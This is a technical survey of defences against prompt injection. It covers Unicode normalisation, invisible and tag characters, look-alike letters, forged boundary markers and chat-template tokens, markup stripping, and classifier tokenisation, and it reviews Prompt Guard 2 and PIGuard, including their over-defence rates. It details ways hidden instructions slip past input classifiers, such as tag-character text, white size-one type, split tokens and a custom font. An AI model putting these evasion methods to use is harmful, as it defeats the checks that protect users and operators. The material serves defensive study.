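A public comment in the Unicode Consortium's *Accumulated Feedback on PRI #540* (2026) requests that the conflicts be documented in the standard, with a note about programs that run NFKC first. It does not request changes to the table. The definition of the skeleton in the August edition still refers only to NFD.

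### What invisible characters are for

The skeleton and the NFKC_Casefold mapping both delete invisible characters regardless of their purpose, which does little harm in a copy that only the classifier reads. The guarded model's copy needs a separate rule for each class of invisible character, because deleting them all damages legitimate text, while leaving them in may give the model instructions that the classifier never saw.

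| Class | Code points | Ordinary use | In the guarded model's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line-break controls | U+200B, U+2060, U+00AD | allow or forbid a line break | delete |
| Joiners | U+200C, U+200D | shape letters, combine emoji | keep where the context calls for them, otherwise flag and delete |
| Variation selectors | U+FE00 to U+FE0F, U+E0100 to U+E01EF | choose a form of the preceding character | keep one, flag and delete a run |
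| Direction marks, embeddings and isolates | U+200E, U+200F, U+061C, U+202A to U+202C, U+2066 to U+2069 | arrange text that mixes directions | keep |
| Direction overrides | U+202D, U+202E | force a display order | flag and delete |
| Tag characters | U+E0020 to U+E007F | flags of England, Scotland and Wales | keep in those flags, otherwise flag and delete |

The line-break controls are the easiest to handle. The zero-width space (U+200B) lets a browser break a long web address, and it can mark word boundaries in Thai and Khmer, which don't use ordinary spaces between words. The soft hyphen (U+00AD) shows where a word may be split at the end of a line. A language model doesn't lay out text in lines, so the program can delete these characters with almost no loss.

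Variation selectors change only a character's appearance, but readers notice the difference. U+FE0F after the heart sign displays it as the red emoji instead of a plain black symbol. Selectors in the higher range choose between forms of a Chinese character, which can matter for writing a Japanese surname correctly. One selector after a suitable character is normal, but a long run of them has no use in ordinary writing and may carry hidden data.

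Direction controls are common in Hebrew and Arabic documents that contain Latin names or numbers. Overrides are riskier because they force letters to appear out of their normal order. paultendo mentions Trojan Source, an attack that Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson disclosed in 2021, which used such characters to show reviewers different code from what the compiler processed. Deleting an override doesn't change the stored order, so the guarded model still receives the text in the same order. The flag matters most when a person must approve the model's next action, since they may see the text in a different order.

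Tag characters deserve the strictest rule because a run of them can spell out a whole sentence in invisible letters. Before deleting a run, the program can convert it to visible letters and check the result with the pattern matcher and the learned classifier. It can keep the characters if they are part of the code for a flag, such as Scotland's. Decoding the run also shows the operator any instruction that someone tried to hide.

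### Joiners and the cost of deleting them

Joiners are the hardest class to handle because some languages need them. In Persian, most letters connect to the next one, and the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) prevents a connection. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of the letters noon, alef, meem, heh, alef and yeh, which mean "names of" without a non-joiner and "a letter" with one between the heh and the second alef. If an application deletes the non-joiner before the text reaches the model, a request to translate a sentence about a letter becomes a request to translate one about names.

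The zero-width joiner (U+200D) has the opposite effect and is used to request a combined form. The Sinhala name of Sri Lanka has one in its first syllable and an ordinary space between its two words. The Consortium points out that the name is still legible without the space. Without the joiner, the first syllable looks completely different, which the Consortium calls unacceptable.

Some emoji also depend on the joiner. The emoji for a woman working in technology consists of a woman, a joiner and a laptop, and if the program deletes the joiner, the reader sees a separate woman and laptop. Many family emoji would likewise become a row of separate people. A reader might still guess the meaning, but an assistant that edits a message and returns it like this has damaged the user's text.

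The standard's answer for words is to accept joiners only in contexts where they have a job to do. There are three rules:

- A non-joiner may stand between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in the Persian example.
- A non-joiner may follow a virama if there is a letter before the virama and another after the non-joiner. A virama is a sign in many South Asian scripts that removes a consonant's built-in vowel and often merges the consonant with the next one. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" needs a non-joiner in this position.
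- A joiner may follow a letter and a virama unless a dependent vowel sign comes next. The Sinhala name of Sri Lanka meets this condition.

An English word can't satisfy any of the three, because Latin letters do not connect in this sense and English has no virama, so a joiner inside "funding" would stand out immediately. The August edition also tightened the first rule. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) allowed vowel points and similar marks between the non-joiner and the following letter, but the new edition does not.

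These rules do not cover emoji, which need a separate check, such as a comparison with Unicode's published list of joined emoji. The rules are designed for everyday text like newspapers and street signs, so a grammar lesson that shows single letters in their connected forms could fail them. They are too loose for Tamil, which needs a joining control in only one case, and most of the other sequences they allow look the same without the control. A joiner that fails the rules is grounds for a flag, but a document about Persian spelling may contain dozens of such joiners.

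The Consortium expects the checks to take little computation because joiners are rare. This holds for ordinary text, but an attacker can submit a document made almost entirely of joiners, so the checks need a resource limit like every other stage.

Extending such rules to all invisible characters is harder. A draft before the Unicode committees in 2026 proposed criteria for identifying misplaced invisible characters, including a rule against the same character twice in a row. In comments published by the Unicode Consortium, David Corbett objected that this rule would reject valid text in Duployan, a family of shorthand scripts that can use two identical controls in a row when several letters overlap a single letter. Very few classifiers will ever receive Duployan text, but his objection shows that a sensible general rule can easily exclude a writing system its authors did not consider.

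### Invisible characters as evidence

An invisible character in the wrong place is evidence of how the text was produced. Nobody types a tag character into the middle of an English word by accident, because ordinary keyboards don't produce one. In the Microsoft campaign, deleting the characters would also have removed the clearest sign that the sender wanted to mislead a filter, leaving text that looked like any other message about money.

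The program should therefore make a record before it deletes any characters. A useful record lists each character's class, the number of characters, their positions and any text they spelled out. The record goes to the final decision stage along with the pattern matches and the learned classifier's score.

The weight the record deserves depends on how often innocent text contains the same characters. Suppose that a misplaced tag character occurs in one malicious message in 100 and in one ordinary message in 100,000. Finding one multiplies the odds that a message is malicious by 1,000. If there is only one malicious message for every 10,000 ordinary ones, the odds are still only one to ten, so most messages with such a character would be harmless. That justifies a closer look, but not automatic blocking. A zero-width space would be much weaker evidence. If it occurred in one malicious web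 page in 100 and one ordinary page in 200, it would only double the odds. These rates are invented, and an operator has to measure the real ones in its own traffic, separately for each class.

Published test sets are of limited help in estimating how often an operator's rules would flag legitimate text. The benchmark that paultendo released for look-alike and invisible characters has 120 malicious cases and 20 benign ones, so a single false alarm changes the measured error rate on the benign cases by five percentage points. All 140 cases are identifiers, so the benchmark doesn't show how often the rules would flag a letter written in Persian, a Russian product review or a message full of emoji. An operator needs a large sample of such texts to measure that.

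## Spacing, markup and the order of the cleaning steps

Visible characters can divide a phrase just as invisible ones can. If a writer puts a hyphen, a line break or formatting marks between two letters, a person or a language model will often still recognise the word, but a pattern matcher will miss it. These characters need more care than tag characters because nearly every document uses them legitimately.

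### Deleting a separator or replacing it with a space

A separator is a character between words or parts of words, such as a space, a hyphen or a line break. A cleaning program can delete separators or replace each one with an ordinary space, with different results.

| Text | Separators become spaces | Separators deleted |
|---|---|---|
| now here | now here | nowhere |
| now-here | now here | nowhere |
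| now, line break, here | now here | nowhere |
| no-where | no where | nowhere |
| n.o.w.h.e.r.e | n o w h e r e | nowhere |

Replacing separators with spaces lets a search for "now here" succeed whether the writer used a space, a hyphen or a line break, but a search for "nowhere" still misses "no-where". Deleting the separators fixes this but also turns the harmless "now here" into "nowhere". No rule can choose correctly every time, because a hyphen may join two words or split one. A matcher may therefore need both a spaced and a joined version of the text.

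The joined view produces more false alarms because it has no word boundaries. In that view, "one of ten" contains "often" and "I am not able" contains "notable". The joined view works best for long phrases such as "system prompt", because unrelated neighbouring words will rarely form the string "systemprompt". Short words are safer to look for in the spaced view.

Unicode also has several kinds of space. *Preparation, Enforcement, and Comparison of Internationalized Strings Representing Nicknames* (Saint-Andre, 2017), an internet standard for names in chat rooms and similar services, converts them all to the ordinary space. It then removes spaces at the beginning and end of the name and reduces each run of spaces inside it to one. The same rules suit the spaced view, except that a classifier must also apply them to line breaks and tabs.

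### Markdown and HTML

Markdown is a plain-text notation that marks bold type with asterisks, so `now**here**` displays as "nowhere" with "here" in bold. HTML, the language of web pages, marks formatting with tags. `now<b>here</b>` also displays as one word, but `now<br>here` displays as two words on separate lines. A program that extracts text from HTML should delete tags that only change the style and put a separator in place of tags that start a new line, paragraph or table cell.

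*Output Sanitization*, from the security company Zscaler, describes a staged version of this for the results that its tools return to AI agents. The program deals with invisible characters first, then removes every HTML tag and comment. It replaces a Markdown image with its description, and a link with its text followed by the address in brackets, so the agent can still read the address. The last stage looks for words such as "system" and "override" in the labels of code blocks.

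Such cleaning has to suit the type of text. A program that treated Java source code as HTML would mistake part of `List<String>` for a tag and leave only `List`. Deleting asterisks as Markdown would turn 2\*3 into 23. A small Rust library, *symbi invis strip*, handles this by offering two functions. One removes only invisible characters and suits any free text. The other also removes HTML comments and code blocks, and the documentation recommends it for short structured fields, where neither has a legitimate use.

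Browsers don't display HTML comments, so a classifier can ignore them if the application extracts the visible text and sends only that to the guarded model. If the application sends the page's source, the classifier must check the comments because the model reads them too. Styling can hide text in the same way. Schneier on Security's *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025) describes a shared document in which a researcher, Bargury, hid a 300-word prompt for ChatGPT in white, size-one type. A person would probably miss it, but a program that extracts the document's text would include it. A classifier that skipped tiny or white text to imitate a human reader would miss the attack.

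### Imitated boundary markers

Applications often put a marker line before and after an untrusted document to show the model where the document begins and ends. If the document contains a copy of the closing marker, the model may treat whatever follows as the application's own words.

Many models also have special tokens that mark the start of a turn by the system, the user or the assistant. *Prompt injection*, a documentation page for the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw, explains that some self-hosted model servers convert the written form of such a token into the real one, even inside a user's text. A web page could then start what looks to the model like a new system message. OpenClaw strips the written forms used by several model families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, from external content. It also recommends server settings that split these strings into ordinary tokens, which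 seems better where available because there is no list of strings to maintain. Neither measure stops a model from following an instruction written in plain words, and OpenClaw also keeps its sandbox and approval rules.

Markers need the same folding as forbidden phrases because a model may accept an imperfect copy of a marker. OpenClaw's developers added these steps one at a time. Their program already converted full-width letters and look-alike angle brackets before searching for markers. A later change, OpenClaw's *fix*, also deletes six invisible characters, including the zero-width space and the soft hyphen but not tag characters, and adds a test for each of the six. OpenClaw's *fix(security): harden replaceMarkers() to catch space/underscore boundary marker variants* covers markers written with spaces instead of underscores. A program that searched for markers in the spaced and joined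 views would catch all these variants with one set of rules.

OpenClaw replaces an imitation with a visible placeholder. Deleting it would be risky, because the text on either side may join to form another imitation. For example, deleting the middle "ab" from "aabb" leaves "ab".

Some legitimate documents, such as a manual for the application itself, contain markers, which is a reason to flag markers rather than remove them. The developer bug-ops describes an agent that flags and logs suspicious phrases, including closing tags that could end its wrapper early. It never silently removes content, except that it cuts off anything beyond 65,536 bytes. The guarded model still receives the imitation markers in this design, so the flag has to affect what the agent may do next.

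Untrusted text can also enter a prompt through places that developers overlook. OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026), a security advisory rated 8.6 out of 10, reports that the OpenClaw assistant inserted the name of the folder it runs in into its system prompt without cleaning it. A folder name containing line breaks or invisible characters could therefore break up the prompt's structure.

### The enclawed function

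Metere (2026), in *enclawed*, describes a hardened version of OpenClaw for regulated industries such as finance and healthcare. It includes a function that cleans untrusted text before the text enters a prompt. The function performs five operations in this order:

1. It replaces ASCII control characters, except the tab, with U+FFFD, the sign for an unreadable character.
2. It removes direction controls (U+202A to U+202E and U+2066 to U+2069).
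3. It removes five zero-width characters (U+200B to U+200D, U+2060 and U+FEFF).
4. It puts the label [USER-CONTENT] before any line that starts with a role name and a colon, such as "system:" or "user:".
5. It inserts a zero-width character before any line of three backticks. In Markdown such a line opens or closes a code block, and the extra character keeps untrusted text from closing the block that the application has put around it.

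The third operation has to precede the fourth so that, if a zero-width space splits the word "system", the function removes the space before it looks for role names. But the first operation, read literally, removes the line breaks that the last two depend on, because ASCII control characters include the line feed. The actual code may well spare line feeds, but anyone who copies the published description should make that exception explicit.

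The fifth operation adds an invisible character, the kind that the third removes. If another program later strips invisible characters, as Microsoft recommends for e-mail, only the backticks remain. A visible label, like the one used for role names, would not be removed.

The five operations do not include NFKC or look-alike folding. A role name in full-width letters would pass through, and a later program that applied NFKC would turn it into the ordinary name. Tag characters also remain, and removing joiners damages Persian text. Omitting look-alike folding is easier to defend, since the output goes to the guarded model and not to a pattern matcher. A separate function searches for suspicious phrases, including commands in capitals, and returns its findings without changing the text.

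Metere aims to turn the most common hidden tricks into visible content. He does not claim a complete defence against prompt injection, which he calls an open research problem. The framework passes all 95 of its adversarial tests. But these are the project's own tests and cover the whole framework, including its audit log and network controls, so they provide little evidence of how well the cleaning function would resist a deliberate attack.

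### Why the order matters

NFKC cannot attach a combining acute accent to the letter e when a zero-width space separates them, because the zero-width space is a starter and blocks recombination.

| Order | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|
| NFKC, then delete invisible characters | e, zero-width space, accent | e, accent |
| Delete invisible characters, then NFKC | e, accent | é |

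In the first order, the result is no longer normalised, and a pattern containing the single code point é will not match it. Laravel AI Guardrails' *Prompt normalization & confusables*, the documentation of a package for the Laravel web framework, gives this order: NFKC, removal of invisible characters, look-alike folding, case folding. It describes no second NFKC pass. Omitting that pass probably makes little difference for English patterns, which rarely contain accents, but French or Vietnamese patterns would miss some matches.

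Deleting invisible characters first solves this case, but look-alike folding can create another. A Cyrillic е followed by an acute accent has no single code point, so NFKC leaves the pair unchanged. Folding then turns the Cyrillic letter into a Latin e, which does have a combined form with that accent. The safe rule is to normalise again after any step that deletes or replaces characters.

Normalisation can also create characters that have a special meaning to a program. *HostSplit Exploitable Antipatterns In Unicode Normalization* (Birch, 2019) gives the example of ℀ (U+2100), which becomes "a/c". A program that checked a web address for slashes before normalising it would miss that slash. Checks for forbidden characters should therefore run after normalisation, like the search for phrases.

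A program should parse markup once, in the original text, before applying NFKC, and treat the result as plain text from then on. NFKC turns the full-width brackets ＜ and ＞ into < and >. If a program removed HTML after this conversion, it could mistake the words between two full-width brackets for a tag and delete them from the classifier's copy of the text, although a browser displays them and the guarded model can read them.

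Some text contains base64, a way of writing arbitrary data in letters and digits. Arcjet's *AI agent security*, a software vendor's guide, recommends decoding only values known to be encoded in the application, because decoding everything that might be base64 produces a lot of noise.

### Repeating until nothing changes

A procedure is idempotent if running it again on its own result changes nothing. Lowercasing and NFKC are each idempotent, but a procedure that performs one after the other may not be. If lowercasing comes first, the sign ㎒ becomes "MHz" in the first round and "mhz" only in the second.

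Saint-Andre gives a Greek letter, ϔ (U+03D4), that needs a second round for the same reason. A message in the mailing-list thread *Applying the rules three times to get a stable output string?* (2017) adds a case caused by spaces. NFKC turns the free-standing ¨ (U+00A8) into a space and a combining mark. The nickname rules remove leading spaces before they normalise, so the first round leaves this space in place and the second removes it.

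The standard's remedy is to repeat the rules until the string stops changing. If the string is still not stable after three more rounds following the first, the program should reject it. The limit is needed because some procedures can take many rounds. For example, a procedure that deletes one "ab" per round from a nested string such as "aaabbb" takes as many rounds as there are pairs, so a long string takes many.

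In *I-D Action*, another thread on the same mailing list, a developer explained that the Go version of the nickname rules relied on programmers to apply the rules repeatedly. He suspected that many would miss the warning in the documentation and apply them only once, and he wanted every such standard to be idempotent.

*Creative usernames and Spotify account hijacking*, published in 2013, describes an attack on Spotify from some years earlier. The service reduced each user name to a canonical form so that "BigBird" and "bigbird" could not belong to different people. But a name in raised capitals, such as ᴮᴵᴳᴮᴵᴿᴰ, became "BIGBIRD" after one pass and "bigbird" after two.

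At registration, Spotify normalised the new username once, found that nobody had the name "BIGBIRD" and created the account. When the new user asked to reset the password, Spotify again normalised the username once and sent a link to that user's address. When the user followed the link, Spotify normalised "BIGBIRD" again, to "bigbird", and set the new password on that account. Two users reported the flaw and demonstrated it on the forum manager's account. Spotify suspended registration for a few hours and later found a handful of hijacked accounts.

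The procedure was meant to give the final result in one pass, but it relied on tables for Unicode 3.2, which did not include the raised capitals. Spotify's library had originally refused characters from outside that version, but an upgrade from Python 2.4 to 2.5 disabled the refusal without warning.

As a stopgap, Spotify accepted only names that the procedure left unchanged. Its permanent fix ran the procedure twice and rejected a name if the results differed. The stopgap would be useless for prose, because a single capital letter would fail the test. A version of the permanent fix would help an input classifier, which can have the same fault. If the classifier approves a string after one pass and the application runs a second before calling the guarded model, the model may receive text that the classifier never checked.

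### A complete pipeline

The following pseudocode combines these steps. The size check has already taken place.

```
function prepare(original):
    record = new_record()
    text = extract_text(original, record)    # parse markup once
    stable = false

    for round in 1 to 4:
        before = text
        text = nfkc(text, record)
        text = delete_invisibles(text, record)
        text = fold_lookalikes(text, record) # mixed-script words
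        text = fold_case(text, record)
        if text == before:
            stable = true
            break

    if not stable:
        return NO_ANSWER, original, record

    spaced = separators_to_spaces(text, record)
    joined = delete_separators(text, record)
    model_copy = clean_for_model(original, spaced, joined, record)
    return original, spaced, joined, model_copy, record
```

The four-round limit follows Saint-Andre's rule of one application and three repetitions. The look-alike step uses a small table of Cyrillic and Greek letters, like the one in Laravel AI Guardrails, because the full Unicode table would turn every "m" into "rn".

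Suppose the operator is looking for the harmless phrase "café menu". The HTML source puts the c in bold, uses a Cyrillic а and a full-width ｆ, and has a zero-width space between the e and its accent.

| Step | Text | Code points |
|---|---|---|
| Original | `<b>C</b>аｆe`, zero-width space, accent, line break, MENU | 18 |
| Extract text | Cаｆe, zero-width space, accent, line break, MENU | 11 |
| Round 1, NFKC | Cаfe, zero-width space, accent, line break, MENU | 11 |
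| Round 1, delete invisible characters | Cаfe, accent, line break, MENU | 10 |
| Round 1, fold look-alikes | Cafe, accent, line break, MENU | 10 |
| Round 1, fold case | cafe, accent, line break, menu | 10 |
| Round 2, NFKC | café, line break, menu | 9 |
| Round 3 | no change | 9 |
| Spaced view | café menu | 9 |
| Joined view | cafémenu | 8 |

After one round, the text would still have contained the accent as a separate code point, and the search would have failed.

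The record holds a map of positions and a list of changes. In this example, the map connects the é in the spaced view to positions 11 to 13 of the original, which held the e, the zero-width space and the accent. The whole word "café" came from positions 4 to 13, a range that also includes the closing bold tag. To avoid deleting the tag, a program that replaces the word should replace only the characters that the map lists for it.

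The list of changes for "café menu" includes five capitals folded to lower case, which are insignificant, but also a zero-width space and a Cyrillic letter inside one Latin word, which deserve attention. The original text is also worth keeping, at least for flagged texts, so that a reviewer can see what arrived and the operator can run it again after updating the tables.

### Which copy the guarded model receives

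Passing the original to the guarded model preserves the user's text exactly, including any disguise that the classifier's tables failed to undo, which a capable model may be able to decode. Passing a fully cleaned copy gives the classifier and the model the same string, but that string has lost its exponents and capitals. Passing the joined view would be worse, since it has no spaces.

Existing programs differ on whether to pass on the cleaned text. Laravel AI Guardrails folds text only for matching and leaves the stored prompt unchanged, while Zscaler sends the agent the cleaned version. Both choices make sense because Laravel screens users' messages, which people expect an assistant to read as written, while Zscaler screens tool output, where formatting matters less.

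The function `clean_for_model` in the pseudocode starts from the original text, handles invisible characters according to their context, and replaces imitated markers with a visible placeholder. It leaves letters, capitals and exponents unchanged. The invisible characters it deletes are already absent from both views, so it cannot create a phrase that the pattern matcher had no chance to find. If an application changes the text further, it should run the whole procedure again on the result.

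### When the display differs from the text

None of this helps if a page displays something other than its stored text. Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (18 March 2026) describes a web page that Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, built to demonstrate the problem. The readable part of the stored text was fan fiction about a video game, which a style sheet hid from visitors by shrinking it and giving it the colour of the background. The page also contained apparent gibberish, but a custom font drew each character as a different letter, so visitors saw instructions for running a command that would give an attacker control of their computer.

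In December 2025 Paz asked eleven assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, whether the page was safe. None recognised the danger, even with prompts designed to draw attention to it. The assistants read the page's source without displaying it, so the result doesn't cover agents that work from screenshots. According to Paz, Microsoft was the only company to address the problem fully. Google gave the report high priority but later closed it, and most of the others replied that social engineering was out of scope.

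The vendors' choice of category is reasonable, because the page did not try to make the assistant disobey anyone, and an input classifier in front of the assistant would have judged exactly the text that the assistant read. But the user had asked about the page on the screen, and the assistant answered about a different text. No cleaning step could have recovered the displayed instructions, because only the font file specified which visible letter each stored character produced.

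To find out what the user saw, a program has to render the page and read the text from the image, as Microsoft's Defender can do with e-mail. It can then compare that text with the stored text and flag large differences. This check matters even more for an agent that works from screenshots, because a classifier that checked only the page's source would judge text that the agent never reads.

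## How learned classifiers handle altered text

Cleaning can undo only the disguises that its rules and tables cover. A learned classifier may still recognise an instruction that contains a few odd characters, as a human reader would, but whether it does depends on how it turns characters into numbers.

### From text to score

Many learned classifiers are encoders, which read a whole passage and judge it instead of writing a reply. One example is Prompt Guard 2, which Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, describe as part of Meta's open-source protections for AI agents. It comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). An encoder of this kind produces a score in four steps:

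1. The tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and finds each one's number in a fixed vocabulary.
2. The model looks up a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, for each token.
3. A stack of layers adjusts each vector according to the others, so "ignore" gets a different vector in "ignore this warning" than in "ignore your instructions".
4. An output layer reduces the result to one number per label, and a formula called softmax converts these numbers into probabilities.

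If the output layer gives 2 for "injection" and −1 for "safe", softmax gives "injection" a probability of e² / (e² + e⁻¹), or about 0.95. The program treats the text as suspect if the threshold is 0.9 but lets it through if the threshold is 0.97. Most scores are further from these thresholds. In Meta's developer guide *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001 and a plain instruction to ignore earlier instructions scores 1.000.

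### Three kinds of tokenizer

Changing a single character affects the first step and every step after it. The table uses a small invented vocabulary to show what happens to the word "garden" when a Cyrillic а replaces the Latin one.

| Tokenizer | "garden" | With a Cyrillic а |
|---|---|---|
| WordPiece | garden | g, а, r, den |
| Byte-level byte-pair encoding | garden | g, byte D0, byte B0, r, den |
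| Unigram | garden | g, а, r, den |

WordPiece splits a word from left to right, at each step taking the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of the remaining text. The vocabulary contains "garden" as a single piece, but the longest piece that matches the start of the altered word is "g".

Byte-level byte-pair encoding starts from single bytes and joins neighbouring pieces in an order learned from its training text. For example, it might build "garden" by joining e and n, then d and en, then a and r, and so on. If a Cyrillic а replaces the Latin a, the joins that depend on the Latin letter never happen. A tokenizer trained on plenty of Russian would at least combine the two bytes of the Cyrillic letter.

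Unigram gives every piece a probability and chooses the division whose pieces have the highest product of probabilities. If "garden" has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and "gar" and "den" have 1 in 1,000 each, Unigram keeps the word whole, because the product for the pair is only 1 in a million. The altered word doesn't contain "garden" or "gar", so Unigram has to divide it into short pieces.

In all three cases, one common token becomes four or five fragments that rarely occur together. The classifier's training data contains few examples of that sequence, but the guarded model may still recognise the word because it is usually far larger and was trained on far more misspelt text. Tokenizers also differ in how they handle a character missing from the vocabulary. WordPiece replaces the entire word with an "unknown" marker, while Unigram usually replaces only the character. The byte-level method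 never needs this marker because its vocabulary contains every byte.

### Different content from the same bytes

Some tokenizers normalise text before splitting it into tokens. The default settings are part of the model's files, so two models can treat the same bytes differently without anyone having decided that they should.

| Input | WordPiece in the original uncased BERT | Unigram with SentencePiece's default rules | Byte-level encoding without normalisation |
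|---|---|---|---|
| "garden" with a full-width g | unchanged | garden | unchanged |
| "garden" with a zero-width space in the middle | garden | gar den | unchanged |
| 2⁵ | unchanged | 25 | unchanged |
| Café | cafe | Café | unchanged |

The uncased version of BERT, an early encoder from Google, lowercases text and removes accents and most invisible characters. SentencePiece, a tokenizer library also from Google, applies NFKC by default, plus some extra rules for spaces. Llama 3 uses a byte-level tokenizer with no normalisation, while the Qwen models also use byte-level tokenizers but apply NFC.

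Prompt Guard 2 and several rival classifiers are built on DeBERTa-v3 encoders, which use SentencePiece. They may therefore convert 2⁵ to 25, while a Llama model behind them keeps the superscript. This difference seldom matters for security. A zero-width space matters more, because one program processes a whole word and the other processes two. An operator can check for such differences by running test strings through both tokenizers, decoding the tokens and comparing the results.

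### Normalising first, or hardening the tokenizer

The simplest remedy is to normalise the text before it reaches the classifier's tokenizer. This works with any classifier, without retraining, and restores "garden" as a single token if the normalisation tables cover the alteration. The normalised text should still resemble the training text, because a classifier trained on text with capitals and punctuation may score lower-case text without punctuation less reliably.

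Developers can instead build the protection into the tokenizer. Chennabasappa and colleagues modified Prompt Guard 2's tokenizer in a way meant to resist broken-up tokens and inserted spaces, but they don't explain how the modification works and report no results for it alone. The new version's gains are the combined effect of this change and three others: more training data, a narrower task, and a new loss function (the formula that measures errors during training) intended to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar harmless text.

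| Model | AUC, English | Attacks detected at 1% false alarms, English | AUC, multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 0.983 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.980 | 97.5% | 0.995 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.995 | 88.7% | 0.942 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. The 86M model has a slightly lower AUC in English than its predecessor, but it detects more than four times as many attacks when the threshold allows 1% false alarms. AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would use, so the third column is the one that matters in practice. However, the figures come from Meta's private test set.

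Chennabasappa and colleagues also replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public test of agents under prompt injection. The 86M model cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 17.6% to 7.5%, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 47.7% to 47.0%. The replay covers one family of injections, so it doesn't measure how well the hardened tokenizer handles respelled text.

### Over-defence

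A classifier can also give too much weight to single tokens. This can lead to over-defence, which means flagging harmless text because it contains words that are common in attacks. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) gives the example of a programmer who asks whether to ignore a warning in some code. One widely used classifier put nearly all its weight on "ignore" and classified the question as an injection.

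To measure the problem, they built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences. They ranked words by frequency in attack data and in ordinary data, and picked those that ranked much higher in the attacks. A language model and three human evaluators removed irrelevant words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 sentences with one of the remaining words, 113 with two and 113 with three, and people checked that the sentences were harmless.

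Li and Liu also trained a classifier of their own, which they later renamed PIGuard. The change was due to licensing issues, according to the model card, Hugging Face's *PIGuard*. It uses DeBERTa-v3 and learned from 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections. The extra step against over-defence is short enough to describe in full:

1. Train the model in the usual way.
2. Give it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any that the model flags has acquired an unjustified bad reputation.
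3. Have a language model write 1,000 harmless texts that use these tokens alone or in groups of two or three.
4. Add the texts to the training data and train again from the beginning.

The following results are from Li and Liu's tests, with the accuracy on NotInject converted to a count.

| Classifier | NotInject sentences flagged, of 339 | Other harmless texts accepted | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
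| Prompt Guard 1 | 336 | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 147 | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 42 | 90.9% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45 | 90.8% | 79.1% |
| PIGuard | 43 | 85.7% | 77.4% |

Neither a high nor a low value in the second column is good by itself. Prompt Guard 1 had a high detection rate because it flagged almost everything, while Llama Guard 3 flagged almost nothing and missed most attacks. PIGuard performed nearly as well as GPT-4o and took about 15 milliseconds per text instead of eight seconds, but it still missed more than a fifth of the attacks.

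Li and Liu report a 30.8% improvement over the best earlier open-source model. This is a relative increase in average accuracy, which rose about 20 percentage points, from 63.8% to 83.5%. The conference version, *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports 30.4%.

Mozilla.ai has tested the model separately. Its documentation page *PIGuard* reports false alarms on 8.4% of NotInject, compared with 12.7% in the original paper, but flags the result for possible contamination, meaning that the model may have seen test material in training. The exact rate also can't come from all 339 sentences, because it doesn't correspond to a whole number of them. The page's results on injections hidden in e-mails and tables are more useful. The model scored 0.86 on e-mails and 0.91 on tables on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed attacks and false alarms.

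### Why normalisation can raise false alarms

Normalisation can cause false alarms if the classifier is prone to over-defence, which means flagging harmless text because it contains a trigger word. Suppose a party invitation says "Ignore the dress code" in decorative mathematical letters. Without normalisation, a byte-level classifier receives a string of rare tokens and no trigger word. NFKC turns the letters into plain ones, and a classifier that overreacts to "ignore" may flag the invitation. The normalisation is correct and the error comes from the classifier, but the operator will first see the false alarm when normalisation is switched on.

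Cleaning can also remove context. A security article might put an example injection in a quotation block, and stripping the markup leaves only the instruction.

Some operators may want to score both the original text and the cleaned copy, and flag the text if either score is high. This catches more attacks but can also cause more false alarms. If each copy has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the combined rate is between 1% and 2%, depending on how often both copies of the same text cause a false alarm.

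### Training on altered copies

Developers can also train the classifier on disguised text by altering each training example in ways the cleaning step might miss and keeping the original label. They need to alter the harmless examples in the same ways as the attacks. Otherwise the classifier learns to treat strange characters as a sign of an attack, and it will flag Persian, mathematics and badly scanned documents.

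Training on altered text can make a classifier flag more harmless text, as Li and Liu found in experiments that varied the format of the text rather than its spelling. Injections in formats such as HTML, CSV and Base64 were rare in their data, so they added 435 synthetic samples covering 17 formats. Detection of attacks rose from 70.2% to 76.0%, but the number of harmless NotInject sentences that the model flagged also rose, from 84 to 121. Adding 1,000 harmless texts and retraining from the beginning reduced that number to 43 without losing the gain in detection. Continuing to train the existing model on the new texts, which takes less computation, reduced it only to 108.

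A few hundred one-sided examples were enough to shift a model trained on more than 76,000 texts. Training on respelled attacks without respelled harmless text would probably have a similar effect. Training on altered copies also covers only the kinds of changes the developers thought of, so it works best as a supplement to normalisation.

### Reading the guarded model's activations

Unlike these remedies, a probe guarantees that the classifier and the guarded model divide the text in the same way. A probe is a small classifier with no tokenizer of its own. It takes as input the guarded model's activations, which are the vectors of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a token. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

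Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built such a probe at Anthropic (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) to detect attempts to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reads all layers of the model. During training, they averaged its scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd token couldn't cause a whole conversation to be flagged, and they gave the most weight to the places where the scores indicated harm most strongly.

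A probe adds very little computation because the guarded model already produces the activations it uses. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or about 21,000 times as many. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges, their probe did better than the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost as well as the larger one, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

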